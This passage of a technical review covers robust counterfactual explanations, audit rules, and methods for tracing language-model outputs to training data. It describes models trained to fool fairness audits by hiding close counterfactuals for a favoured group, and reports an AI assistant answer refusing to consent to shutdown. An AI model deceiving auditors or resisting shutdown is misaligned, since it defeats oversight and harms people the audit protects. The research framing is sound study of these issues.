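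Their alternative chooses the decision and the counterfactuals together by treating networks and counterfactuals as arguments in a debate. Each network supports its own counterfactual. Two networks attack each other if they give different predictions, and a network and a counterfactual attack each other if the counterfactual doesn't change that network's prediction. The method then returns the largest group of arguments that don't attack each other and can counter every attack from outside the group.

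This group always contains a network and a counterfactual that works for all its networks, but its decision may differ from the majority's. Suppose three networks refuse a loan and two approve it. If each refusing network's counterfactual fails on the other two, while each approving network's counterfactual works on the other, the two approving networks form the largest group and the applicant gets the loan. Jiang and colleagues conclude that giving up majority voting doesn't compromise accuracy. That holds for the reoffending data, where accuracy with 30 networks was 85.8%, compared with 85.9% for majority voting, but on the credit data accuracy fell from 70.9% to 68.2%. Giving priority to the more accurate networks raised it to 71.0%.

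### Moving to where models agree

Models tend to disagree most where they had little training data. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this to avoid comparing many models for every suggestion. Its method, DensityFlow, mixes random points into the training data and trains a network to sort inputs into the usual classes plus an extra class for the random points. Because the random points are spread evenly, the score for "approved" minus the score for "random" rises with the density of approved cases. A second network moves the applicant's data towards approval, with penalties for moving it far or into a sparse region.

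Tan and colleagues tested the suggestions on seven kinds of classifier, from nearest neighbours to tree ensembles, and measured validity as the average share of suggestions that the classifiers accepted.

| Dataset | Validity of DensityFlow | Without the density penalty | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 90% | 82% | 75% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 73% | 64% | 61% |
| Home loans (HELOC) | 76% | 72% | 77% |
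| Blood donation | 66% | 50% | 51% |

The clearest evidence that density helps is the difference of 4 to 17 percentage points between the second and third columns. The comparison with other methods is less fair, because some of them were designed for a single model whose parameters are known. With too few random points, the second network took shortcuts through sparse regions and produced what Tan and colleagues describe as adversarial examples. They also warn that density is an imperfect stand-in for legitimacy, since some sound cases are rare. For example, an applicant with a rare but sound financial profile could be advised to become more like everyone else. Tan and colleagues recommend using density alongside other checks.

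### What agreement costs

Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, fixes how far a person can move and looks for the input within that budget that the least favourable model scores highest. The method, ORPM, works like a repeated game:

1. Give every model the same weight.
2. Find the input within the budget that has the lowest weighted loss.
3. Raise the weights of the models that still have a high loss on that input.
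4. Repeat, usually 200 times.

The models may be of different types, because ORPM needs only some way of carrying out step 2 for them.

Jabbari also distinguishes two reasons why agreement is hard. The table covers 24 linear models of German credit data with a budget of 2, enough for a person to change one feature by two standard deviations.

| Requirement | Share of cases in which it can be met |
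|---|---|
| A single model accepts a suggestion (average over the models) | 92.5% |
| Every model accepts a suggestion, which may differ between models | 64.4% |
| Every model accepts the same suggestion | 57.2% |

Most of the loss comes from the strictest models, for which some people can't reach approval within the budget. Requiring a common suggestion loses only another 7 points. ORPM found a common suggestion in 57.1% of cases, which is almost the maximum. With a budget of 5, it found one in 99.7%.

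Suggestions that work on a known set of models may fail on new ones. Jabbari computed suggestions using 12 neural networks and then tried them on 50 others of the same design. On data about Polish companies, with a budget of 3, 94% of ORPM's suggestions worked on all 12 networks, and 88% worked on all 50 new ones. On the German credit data, the figures were 94% and 20%. A method that looked for the smallest change that worked on all 12 networks did equally well on those, but none of its suggestions worked on all 50 new ones in either dataset. This fits Rawal and colleagues' finding that the advice that takes the least effort to follow is the most fragile.

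For tree models, ORPM needs an exact solver because a tree's output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. With five trees trained on the reoffending data and a budget of 2, ORPM satisfied all five trees in 62.5% of cases, compared with 46% for an adapted version of RobX. Two methods that replaced the trees with smooth approximations did so in 10% and 14.5% of cases.

A larger budget can make recourse more or less equal between groups. On one credit dataset, doubling the budget narrowed the gap in success between people under 40 and older people from 36.7 to 19.6 percentage points. On the reoffending data, it widened the gap between men and women from 7.0 to 16.5 points. Many of the confidence intervals are wide, so the direction of these changes is more informative than their size.

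### Models built to mislead an audit

An auditor might check a lender for discrimination by comparing how much men and women would have to change in their applications to get a loan. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2021 how a lender could pass this test with an unfair model. They trained models so that a standard counterfactual search starting from a person's actual data finds only distant counterfactuals, at similar distances for both groups. If the search starts from slightly altered data, it finds a much closer counterfactual, but only for members of the favoured group. In experiments on loan and violent crime data, the small alteration reduced the change needed for a better outcome to as little as a twentieth for some groups.

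The trick works because these searches follow gradients and can stop at a local minimum. The distance they report is therefore an upper limit on the distance to the nearest counterfactual, just as robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper limit on the true value. Comparing the upper limits for two groups doesn't show which group is closer to its nearest counterfactuals.

An auditor can make the deception harder by restarting the search from many altered inputs. To rule it out, the auditor needs an exact method, such as integer programming or MACE, which requires the model's parameters. An auditor who sees only the lender's own explanations can do neither. Slack and colleagues also found that small alterations to the input can lead to very different counterfactuals in general, so even an audit of an honest lender may be misleading.

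### Assumptions about people's lives

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan argued in 2020 that counterfactual explanations are useful only under assumptions that are easy to overlook:

- **A change in a feature corresponds to an action.** "Reduce your debt by 5" doesn't tell an applicant whether to sell a car or work longer hours, and the two may affect other features differently.
- **The training data show how hard a change is.** Dividing by the median absolute deviation treats 10 more in income as the same effort for a nurse and a lawyer.
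- **The features matter only for this decision.** A second job may secure the loan and leave nobody at home to look after the children.
- **The model is stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes.** In a model that is not monotonic, an applicant who needs an income of 40 could earn 45 and be worse off. A lender that also sets interest rates has more than two outcomes.

The robust methods deal only with stability, and the causal methods of 2020 and 2021 deal mainly with side effects among the recorded features. To deal with the other problems, the lender would have to know much more about each applicant. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox, because explanations meant to respect people's autonomy would then require intruding on their lives. They also point out that whoever chooses among many true explanations has considerable power. A lender could always mention the change most profitable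 for itself.

### Seven impossible combinations

Some limits of counterfactual explanations follow from logic alone. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) defines nine properties that one might want from an explainer, which is any procedure that takes a classifier and a case and returns explanations. An explanation is a set of feature values, which can be values that the case has ("if your debt were not 10, the answer would be different") or values that it lacks ("if your income were 40, the answer would be different").

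They prove that seven combinations of these properties are impossible. All seven include the property of always giving at least one explanation, so the table lists only the other properties in each.

| Further requirements | Why no explainer can meet them for every classifier |
|---|---|
| Give a non-empty explanation using only values shared by all cases with the same decision | Those cases may have no value in common |
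| Name values that the case has, such that every way of changing them changes the decision | For some cases, any choice of values leaves a change that keeps the decision |
| Name values that the case lacks, such that no case with those values gets the old decision | In exclusive-or, changing one feature flips the answer, but changing both restores it |
| Give a non-empty explanation that uses only values the case has and only values it lacks | No value is both |
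| Name values that the case has, such that inserting them changes the decision | Inserting them changes nothing |
| Give the same non-empty explanation for all cases with the same decision, using values each case has | Those cases may have no value in common |
| Give the same non-empty explanation for all cases with the same decision, using values each case lacks | Together, those cases may already contain every value |

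Two of these are obvious contradictions. The third row matters more in practice, because it concerns whether a counterfactual still holds when other features change. Under the original loan rule, "income 40" is enough for our applicant, whose debt is 10, but not for someone with a debt of 20. If nobody's debt exceeds 50, "income 120" is enough for everyone. That explanation holds whatever happens to the applicant's debt, but it requires nine times the increase in income. Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods give the weaker kind, which is certain only if every other feature stays the same.

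An explainer can avoid all seven results by sometimes returning no explanation. The results also apply only to explainers that must work for every classifier, so a particular model may allow a combination that is impossible in general. For example, the loan rule allows the stronger promise, but exclusive-or doesn't.

### Do the explanations help people?

In a 2022 experiment by Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne, 127 volunteers saw decisions by a simple AI system and then predicted further ones. Those given counterfactual explanations predicted more accurately than those given no explanation, but no more accurately than those given causal explanations. Participants nevertheless found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than causal ones and trusted them more, so satisfaction is a poor substitute for testing what people have learned. They also understood explanations about categories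 more easily than explanations about numbers such as income, a difference that search methods do not take into account.

In a 2022 experiment by Ulrike Kuhl, André Artelt and Barbara Hammer, beginners played a game in which they had to work out how a system behaved from counterfactual feedback. Those shown plausible counterfactuals, which stay close to real data, learned less than those shown the counterfactuals closest to the original input, although the two groups reported similar experiences. The result points to a drawback of density-guided methods. Suggestions deep inside the approved region are more likely to survive retraining, but they include changes that the decision didn't require, so they show less precisely where the boundary is.

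The evidence on decisions comes from a smaller experiment, in which Min Hun Lee and Chong Jun Chew asked seven therapists and ten laypeople in 2023 to judge the movements of stroke patients with help from an AI system. Both groups relied too much on the system when it was wrong. Counterfactual explanations reduced this reliance by 21% compared with explanations that highlighted important features. The result is promising but not established, because the experiment covered only 17 people and one task. None of the three experiments followed applicants who acted on advice, so they don't show whether counterfactuals help anyone get a loan.

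### Language models explaining their own answers

A user can ask a language model what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether the reply is correct. They had seven models predict incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four features. Each dataset contained every combination of feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936, and they recorded each model's prediction for every one. This let them identify the exact closest counterfactual for every case, which is not possible with ordinary text.

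They then asked each model to change an input so that its prediction would flip, and checked its prediction on the changed input in a new conversation. With no further instructions, the models almost always succeeded but changed the input far more than necessary. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 flipped its own prediction every time, yet on the heart data it overshot the nearest counterfactual by an average of half the span of the dataset. When asked how a house could be worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house in 46% of cases, which is a true answer but gives the user almost no information.

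When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models changed too little. On the income data, the average share of changes that flipped the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Across the three datasets, the models found an exact closest counterfactual in 15% of cases, up from 3% without the instruction, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

Mayne and colleagues also looked for the cause of these failures. Inconsistent predictions explain few of them, since 91% of one model's failed suggestions also failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. Arithmetic isn't the main problem either, because the reasoning models could pick the nearest of four inputs at least 98% of the time. In 30 samples of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer, but discussed the decision boundary of some other model. Explicitly telling it to predict its own answer raised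 its success rate only from 21% to 23%. The researchers suggest that training does not push models to become good at this.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. The share of edits that flipped the model's own prediction rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. In larger models, a greater share of the edits also fell on words that people had marked as important.

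When a model had to name the reasons for its answer before editing them, its edits were smaller and closer to what people had marked. But they flipped the prediction less often, so they were less faithful explanations of the model.

These results don't contradict those of Mayne and colleagues, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text stayed the same, and nobody knows the smallest edit that would flip a film review. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for newer ones. The check is easy to run, though, because anyone can give the changed input to the model in a new conversation.

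### What the law now asks for

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice answered much of the legal question that Wachter and colleagues faced in 2017. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible.

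The court added that it could be sufficient to tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the court did not require that the change be the nearest one, that the person be able to make it, or that the advice remain valid after retraining. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. That procedure could give a court details that an auditor would need to detect a manipulated model.

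Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Under the Act's original timetable, the article was to apply from August 2, 2026. It doesn't mention counterfactuals, so a lender could comply by giving the main reasons for a refusal without saying what would have reversed it.

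## Tracing language model outputs to training data, 2022 to 2026

Anyone can check a language model's explanation of what would have changed its answer by running the model on the changed input. Checking which training texts led to the answer would require training a second model without them, which costs millions of dollars for a large model. Since 2022, researchers have therefore adapted influence functions and related methods to language models. In 2026, several groups tested these methods by changing the training data and retraining, mostly with small models.

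A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss on a text is the sum of −log *p* over the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to each one. Pretraining fits the model to a huge general corpus, and fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset, such as questions with good answers.

### Why the earlier methods do not scale

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) identifies two bottlenecks, one of which is the inverse Hessian. Koh and Liang's stochastic estimation avoids storing the Hessian, but it can take thousands of steps for each question, and each step requires at least as much computation as a gradient. Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image networks with 300 million parameters.

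The other bottleneck is computing the gradient needed to score each training text. Scoring a whole corpus for one question takes about as much computation as pretraining, and each further question takes as much again. Storing the gradients doesn't help, because they are so large that reading them from disk takes longer than recomputing them.

Many earlier papers saved time by using only the last layer to estimate influence. Grosse and colleagues found that in a 52-billion-parameter model, influence was on average about equally strong in all parts of the network, so this shortcut would miss most of the influence.

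### Factored curvature

Grosse and colleagues measure the influence of a text on the log-probability of a given answer. A score of 1 means that adding one copy of the text to the training data would raise this log-probability by about 1, which multiplies the answer's probability by 2.7. They approximate the inverse Hessian with EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature:

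1. Replace the Hessian with a version that treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters. This version never curves downwards, so damping is enough to make it invertible.
2. Ignore the curvature between different layers.
3. Split each layer's curvature into two factors. For one token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of the layer's inputs **a** and the gradient **s** with respect to its outputs. If **a** and **s** are independent, it is enough to know *A*, the average of **aa**ᵀ, and *S*, the average of **ss**ᵀ. Multiplying a gradient matrix *V* by the inverse curvature then gives *S*⁻¹*VA*⁻¹.
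4. Keep the directions (eigenvectors) that *A* and *S* define, but measure the average squared gradient along each direction instead of relying on independence.
5. Multiply the answer's gradient by the inverse once, then take its dot product with the gradient of each training text.

Step 3 saves the most memory. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 16 trillion entries, while *A* and *S* together have 17 million.

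A layer with a single weight shows why step 4 matters. Suppose half the tokens have a squared input of 1 and a squared output gradient of 9, and the other half have 9 and 1. The true curvature is the average product, 9. Multiplying the two averages gives 5 × 5 = 25, which would make influence through this weight almost three times too small. Step 4 measures the average product directly, so it gets 9. With more weights, EK-FAC is still an approximation, because its directions come from step 3.

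Grosse and colleagues reduced the number of training gradients they had to compute by compressing the gradients of many answers and holding hundreds in memory. They could then compute each training text's gradient once and use it for all these answers. They also tried scoring only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the question. This takes much less computation, but it excludes related texts with different wording.

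In tests on small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC matched stochastic estimation in accuracy, was far faster when there were several queries, and outperformed the plain dot product of two gradients. Accuracy here means agreement with the proximal Bregman response function, not with the effect of retraining.

### Compressed gradients

Another approach is to compress the gradients before calculating the curvature. For example, the gradients (1, 2) and (3, 1) have a dot product of 5. Adding the entries of each gives 3 and 4, whose product is 12. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives −1 and 2, whose product is −2. The average of 12 and −2 is 5, the original dot product. One random combination of plus and minus signs gives a poor estimate, but averaging over a few thousand combinations preserves the dot products of gradients with millions of entries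 fairly well.

TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats the network as a linear model whose features are compressed gradients. The compression makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert directly. TRAK averages its scores over several separately trained models, which reduces the noise from any one training run but multiplies the compute needed for training.

Tyler Chang and colleagues designed TrackStar (2025) to trace outputs to pretraining data. It estimates curvature from the compressed gradients of both training texts and questions, corrects the gradients for it, and scales each one to length 1 so that a few texts with very large gradients don't dominate every ranking. They applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and a corpus of 160 billion tokens, without filtering the texts first. Once the compressed gradients are stored, handling a new question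 only requires computing its gradient and searching the stored ones.

### Following the training run backwards

EK-FAC and TrackStar use the final model. Trajectory methods instead estimate how leaving out an example at step *t** would have changed everything afterwards. In Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, the basic estimate of the change in a test loss is

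η ∇*L*(*z*_test, θ_T)ᵀ [ (*I* − ηH_{T−1}) … (*I* − ηH_{t*+1}) ] ∇*L*(*z*, θ_{t*}),

where η is the step size, θ_T the final parameters and *H*_t the Hessian at step *t*. The product in square brackets shows what happens to the change during the rest of training. With one parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and a step size of 0.5, every later step multiplies the change by 0.75, so after ten steps less than 6% of it is left. In a direction without curvature, the change survives in full.

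SOURCE, which Juhan Bae and colleagues published in 2024, divides the training run into a few segments and assumes that gradients and curvature are constant within each, so it doesn't have to calculate thousands of separate factors. In the example, the ten factors reduce to 0.75¹⁰. The method needs checkpoints from each segment and fits an EK-FAC approximation to them.

MAGIC makes no such assumption. With the random seed and data order fixed, it works backwards through every step of the training run to calculate the exact derivative of a chosen output with respect to each training example's weight. Its prediction of the effect of removing an example completely is still approximate, because it extrapolates linearly from that derivative. One backward pass scores every training example, but each output needs its own pass.

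| Method | What it estimates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | How the trained model would respond while staying close to its parameters | One curvature fit, then a gradient for every text, shared among questions |
| TRAK | The average output of models trained on random subsets | Several trained models and a compressed gradient per text from each |
| TrackStar | The similarity of the corrected gradients of a text and a question | Two passes over the texts, then a cheap search per question |
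| SOURCE | The effect of removing an example, given roughly how training went | Gradients and curvature at several checkpoints |
| MAGIC | The effect on one exact training run | A backward pass through the whole run for each question |

A trajectory method can still be inaccurate if it assumes a different optimizer from the one used in training. Most derivations assume plain gradient steps, but most modern models use AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradients and their squares and rescales each parameter's step. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared the estimates from both versions with the results of retraining with an example left out of a single update. The table shows rank correlations for the largest and smallest step sizes.

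| Model and data | Step size | Assuming plain steps | Using AdamW's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia articles | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia articles | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Correcting the optimiser roughly doubled the correlations, but the estimate for Llama was still poor when the step size was large. In tests on handwritten digits, almost all of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grows with the step size and the number of training steps left. Both language model experiments started from pretrained models, so the estimates may well be worse for texts used early in a long pretraining run.

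### Influence in models of different sizes

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four pretrained models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most questions, they searched at least 10 million texts of 512 tokens each, only a fraction of the pretraining data.

No single text had much influence. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none reached 1 for the eight answers that Grosse and colleagues plotted. The scores were still very unequal. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the question. The researchers conclude that typical answers don't come from copying a handful of texts.

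To test whether the method would detect copying, they asked the model for famous passages, and the top 100 texts all contained nearly the same words. The top score was 0.452 for the opening of Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, but only 0.009 for the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*. A model that is already almost certain of a sentence can't become much more certain, so a low score doesn't mean the text was unimportant.

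The most influential texts changed with model size. In one answer, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to "continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the top texts shared little with this answer except words like "continue" and "existing". For the largest, they included a science-fiction scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. For an answer about producing paperclips, one influential text for the smallest model was the word "paper" repeated over and over, while the largest model's top texts were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

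These comparisons depend on reading through lists of texts. The assistant that gave the answers was also larger than the pretrained models and had been fine-tuned, so the scores show what makes such an answer likely in the pretrained models, not why the assistant gave it.

### Word order

For the question of who was the first president of the United States, the influential texts mentioned the office before George Washington. Grosse and colleagues tested this pattern with an invented fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and measured how much various sentences influenced the model's prediction of the name. Reworded sentences remained highly influential as long as the name came last. When the name came first, influence dropped sharply, and deleting the rest of the sentence made no further difference, so the little influence that remained came from the name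 rather than its link to the office.

Translations showed the same effect. Texts with English followed by Mandarin influenced a translation into Mandarin much more than the same texts in reverse order. In one case, reversing the order lowered the influence score from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin part alone.

A possible reason is that a network processes input words in its lower layers and forms its predictions in the upper ones. The two sets of layers share no weights, so learning to predict a name after an office doesn't teach the network to predict the office after the name. Influence functions describe only small changes around the final parameters, so they might miss ways that training connects the two directions. But Lukas Berglund and colleagues found a similar limit in 2023 when they fine-tuned models on statements of the form "A is B". The models often failed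 to answer questions about "B is A".

### Keyword search and fact tracing

Fact tracing tests whether a method finds the training texts that state a fact. The usual baseline is BM25, a search formula from the 1990s that doesn't use the language model. It scores each text by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. In one version, a word that appears in 10 of a million texts has a weight of 11.5, and a word that appears in half of them has a weight of 0.7.

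BM25 is hard to beat. In 2022, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts it had not known, and BM25 found the relevant examples better than TracIn or comparing the model's internal representations did. Chang and colleagues found that BM25 also beat TrackStar at finding texts that state a fact. But when they trained the model for one more step on the texts each method had found, TrackStar's texts raised the probability of the correct answer more than BM25's did.

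This suggests that the two methods measure different things. A text can state a fact but have little influence because the model learned it from many others. A text that mentions Paris but not France can still make "Paris" a more likely answer to a question about capitals. If so, BM25's lead in fact tracing does not prove that influence scores are wrong.

In 2025 Laura Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC to compare factual questions with reasoning questions, such as simple arithmetic, in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) report in *Under the Influence* that a text supporting the fact was among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases. For reasoning questions, the answer rarely appeared in the top texts. Those texts often showed a procedure for solving the same kind of problem instead, such as a formula or code, so a search for the answer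 would have missed them. The same texts also tended to influence answers to different questions of that kind. However, Ruis and colleagues didn't retrain the models without these texts, so the evidence for their importance depends on the accuracy of EK-FAC.

### Removing a property from the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues retrained models to find out whether the scores point to texts that matter. Their test has three steps:

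1. Find every training sentence with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun, and remove these sentences from the corpus.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the reduced one. Keep only the test sentences that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong. For example, the first should find "The boy hurt himself" more likely than "The boy hurt herself".
3. Calculate influence scores for the full model and count how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences have the property.

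Third, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on the wrong version from its influence on the right one. A training sentence about boys or injuries should affect both versions about equally, so the difference mostly reflects the pronoun.

The models resembled GPT-2 and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers tested four grammatical properties and facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For each fact, they removed every sentence that mentioned both names, and if the names were rarer, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one. Scoring the whole corpus would have taken too long, so they scored a sample of about 5 million sentences. The table shows the results for the largest models.

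| Property | Best share of the top ten | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 86% | K-FAC | Worse |
| Questions such as "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% | K-FAC | About equal |
| Words that need a negation, such as "anymore" | Up to 51% | K-FAC | Worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% | K-FAC | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% | TrackStar | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | TrackStar | Worse |

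K-FAC is EK-FAC without the correction in step 4, and that correction made no clear difference here. Plain gradient similarity did worst throughout. BM25 scores perfectly on reflexives because the two versions of each test sentence differ only in a word like "himself", and every sentence with that word has the property. For facts, the comparison is unfair to BM25 because subtracting the wrong version leaves it little more than the answer word to match. BM25 did much better when the researchers scored only the correct sentence.

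Many of the other high-scoring sentences were relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. Step 3 counts only sentences with both names, although the researchers had also removed many that had only one. The 26% and 35% therefore understate how much of the removed text the methods found.

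Some results do look like errors. About 22% of the top sentences for facts had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame this on scaling gradients to equal length, which gives a single name in a short text too much weight.

Removing the sentences lowered accuracy on facts by less than 4 percentage points, compared with 32 points for "anymore" and similar words. Only 261 Wikipedia facts met the condition in step 2. So for most facts the models knew, no set of sentences could serve as the ground truth, and the results apply to an unusual minority. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of these cases may be due to chance.

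### Invented facts and diluted scores

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sought a clearer ground truth by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value. Only the documents about a function could have taught the model its value. The researchers measured recall, the share of a fact's *N* documents that appear among the *N* highest-scoring documents.

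With one document per fact, TRAK had a recall of about 0.9 and EK-FAC 0.70. With 50 documents per fact, these fell to less than 0.1 and 0.45. The other gradient methods, including TrackStar and SOURCE, never reached 0.35. BM25 did well because every function had a unique name. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero. (Such documents might really help the model answer in that format, in which case a high score for them isn't entirely wrong.)

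Yu and colleagues attributed much of the problem to the loss. For a token with probability *p*, the gradient of −log *p* equals the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), multiplied by 1 − *p*. The better the model has learned a fact, the smaller this factor is for the token that states it. If the model predicts that token with a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.01, while an unimportant token with a probability of 0.5 has a factor of 0.5. Summing the gradients of all the tokens in a document reduces the crucial token's share further.

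They made two changes, using log-odds gradients and averaging only the highest token scores. In one test with 50 documents per fact, the plain gradient dot product had a recall of 0.01. Averaging only the top ten token scores raised it to 0.30, using log-odds gradients alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the combination improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points on average.

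The more convincing evidence comes from retraining the model without the highest-ranked documents in an existing fact-tracing dataset. With log-odds, removing the documents TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% without them. For EK-FAC, both changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Choosing the top tokens made little difference on this dataset, and nobody knows how many to keep outside a benchmark.

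The factor 1 − *p* belongs in the influence formula, because giving slightly less weight to a well-learned text changes the model very little. But the formula fails when someone removes all the texts that state a fact, for much the same reason it failed for the point at x = 10 in the regression example, where a small residual made a large effect look small.

### Deleting, doubling or rewriting

If influence scores predicted the effect of changing the data, developers could use them to adjust a model's behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, targeting their tendency to decline to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples, selected 2.5% of them from either end of the ranking, and retrained with the same data order.

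Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak, unstable effects, no better than doing the same to random examples. The behaviour sometimes changed in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Other weights produced no consistent pattern either.

Rewriting the answers worked much better. When the researchers kept the selected questions but replaced the answers with refusals to guess, the models declined to answer more often. Replacing them with direct answers made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples, and the researchers saw a similar contrast for refusals of unsafe requests.

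The scores picked out examples related to the behaviour, such as a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, but failed to predict the effect of deleting them, which is what the formula is supposed to do. The success of rewriting the examples can't confirm the formula, because rewriting changes an example's gradient. An influence ranking may therefore be useful for choosing which examples to edit but not which to delete.

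### Agreement between methods

Different attribution methods often select different training texts. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text representations from a separate model, or shared words. Rankings from different types of method had little in common, and this hardly changed with the model or dataset. On instruction data, the word-matching method BM25 often matched texts because they repeated the same prompt template, while methods using gradients or internal states tended to group texts that called for similar behaviour.

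Within the gradient group, the ranking from influence functions had almost no average correlation with rankings from plain gradients. Yet Schoenegger and Roth could usually use one ranking to predict which of two texts would be higher in the other, and they suggest that this agreement explains why different methods often do equally well in applications. But their predictor learns a separate weight for each question, and the weight can be negative, so it can predict a ranking perfectly from its reverse. If two rankings for the same question agree on most pairs, they must also be correlated. Good predictions with a low average correlation may therefore mean that the methods agree on some questions and give roughly opposite rankings on others.

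### Noise and groups

Some objections would apply even to a perfect calculation. One is that retraining adds noise, which had already complicated tests on image networks. This noise can exceed the effect of a single text, so Bruno Mlodozeniec and colleagues argued in 2025 that attribution should describe how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data. Suppose every run on the full corpus gives an answer a probability of 0.5, but without a certain text, half the runs give it 0.9 and half give it 0.1. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so comparing averages would miss the text's effect.

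They also showed that this view yields influence functions as a limit of differentiating through training, without assuming that the loss has a single minimum. This justifies the formula for neural networks better than its original derivation did. Under this view, testing the formula properly requires many training runs for each change to the data, which is infeasible for large models.

Documents that state the same fact can hide one another's influence, like the twin points in the regression example. Adding up their scores then underestimates the effect of removing all of them. This group effect may be what matters for compensating authors or removing someone's data from a model.

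### Scoring a concept instead of an answer

The loss on an answer also depends on its topic, style and format, so a training text can score highly because of any of these. Sindlinger and colleagues removed most of their effect by comparing two nearly identical sentences. This made a large difference for reflexives and for words like "anymore", but no such pair exists for most answers.

As another remedy, Matthew Kowal and colleagues proposed in 2026 to measure a training text's influence on a concept instead of on the loss. Researchers can represent a concept, such as flattery, as a direction in the space of a network's neuron outputs. The score estimates how much a training text moves the network along that direction. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Kowal's team found that loss-based scores pick out texts related to generic concepts in the question, while concept-based scores find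 texts with the target trait more directly.

This approach depends on how well the chosen direction represents the concept. If the direction for flattery also responds to polite language, polite texts will score highly even if none of them flatters anyone. Concept-based scores still describe one text at a time, so they too can underestimate the joint effect of a group of texts.
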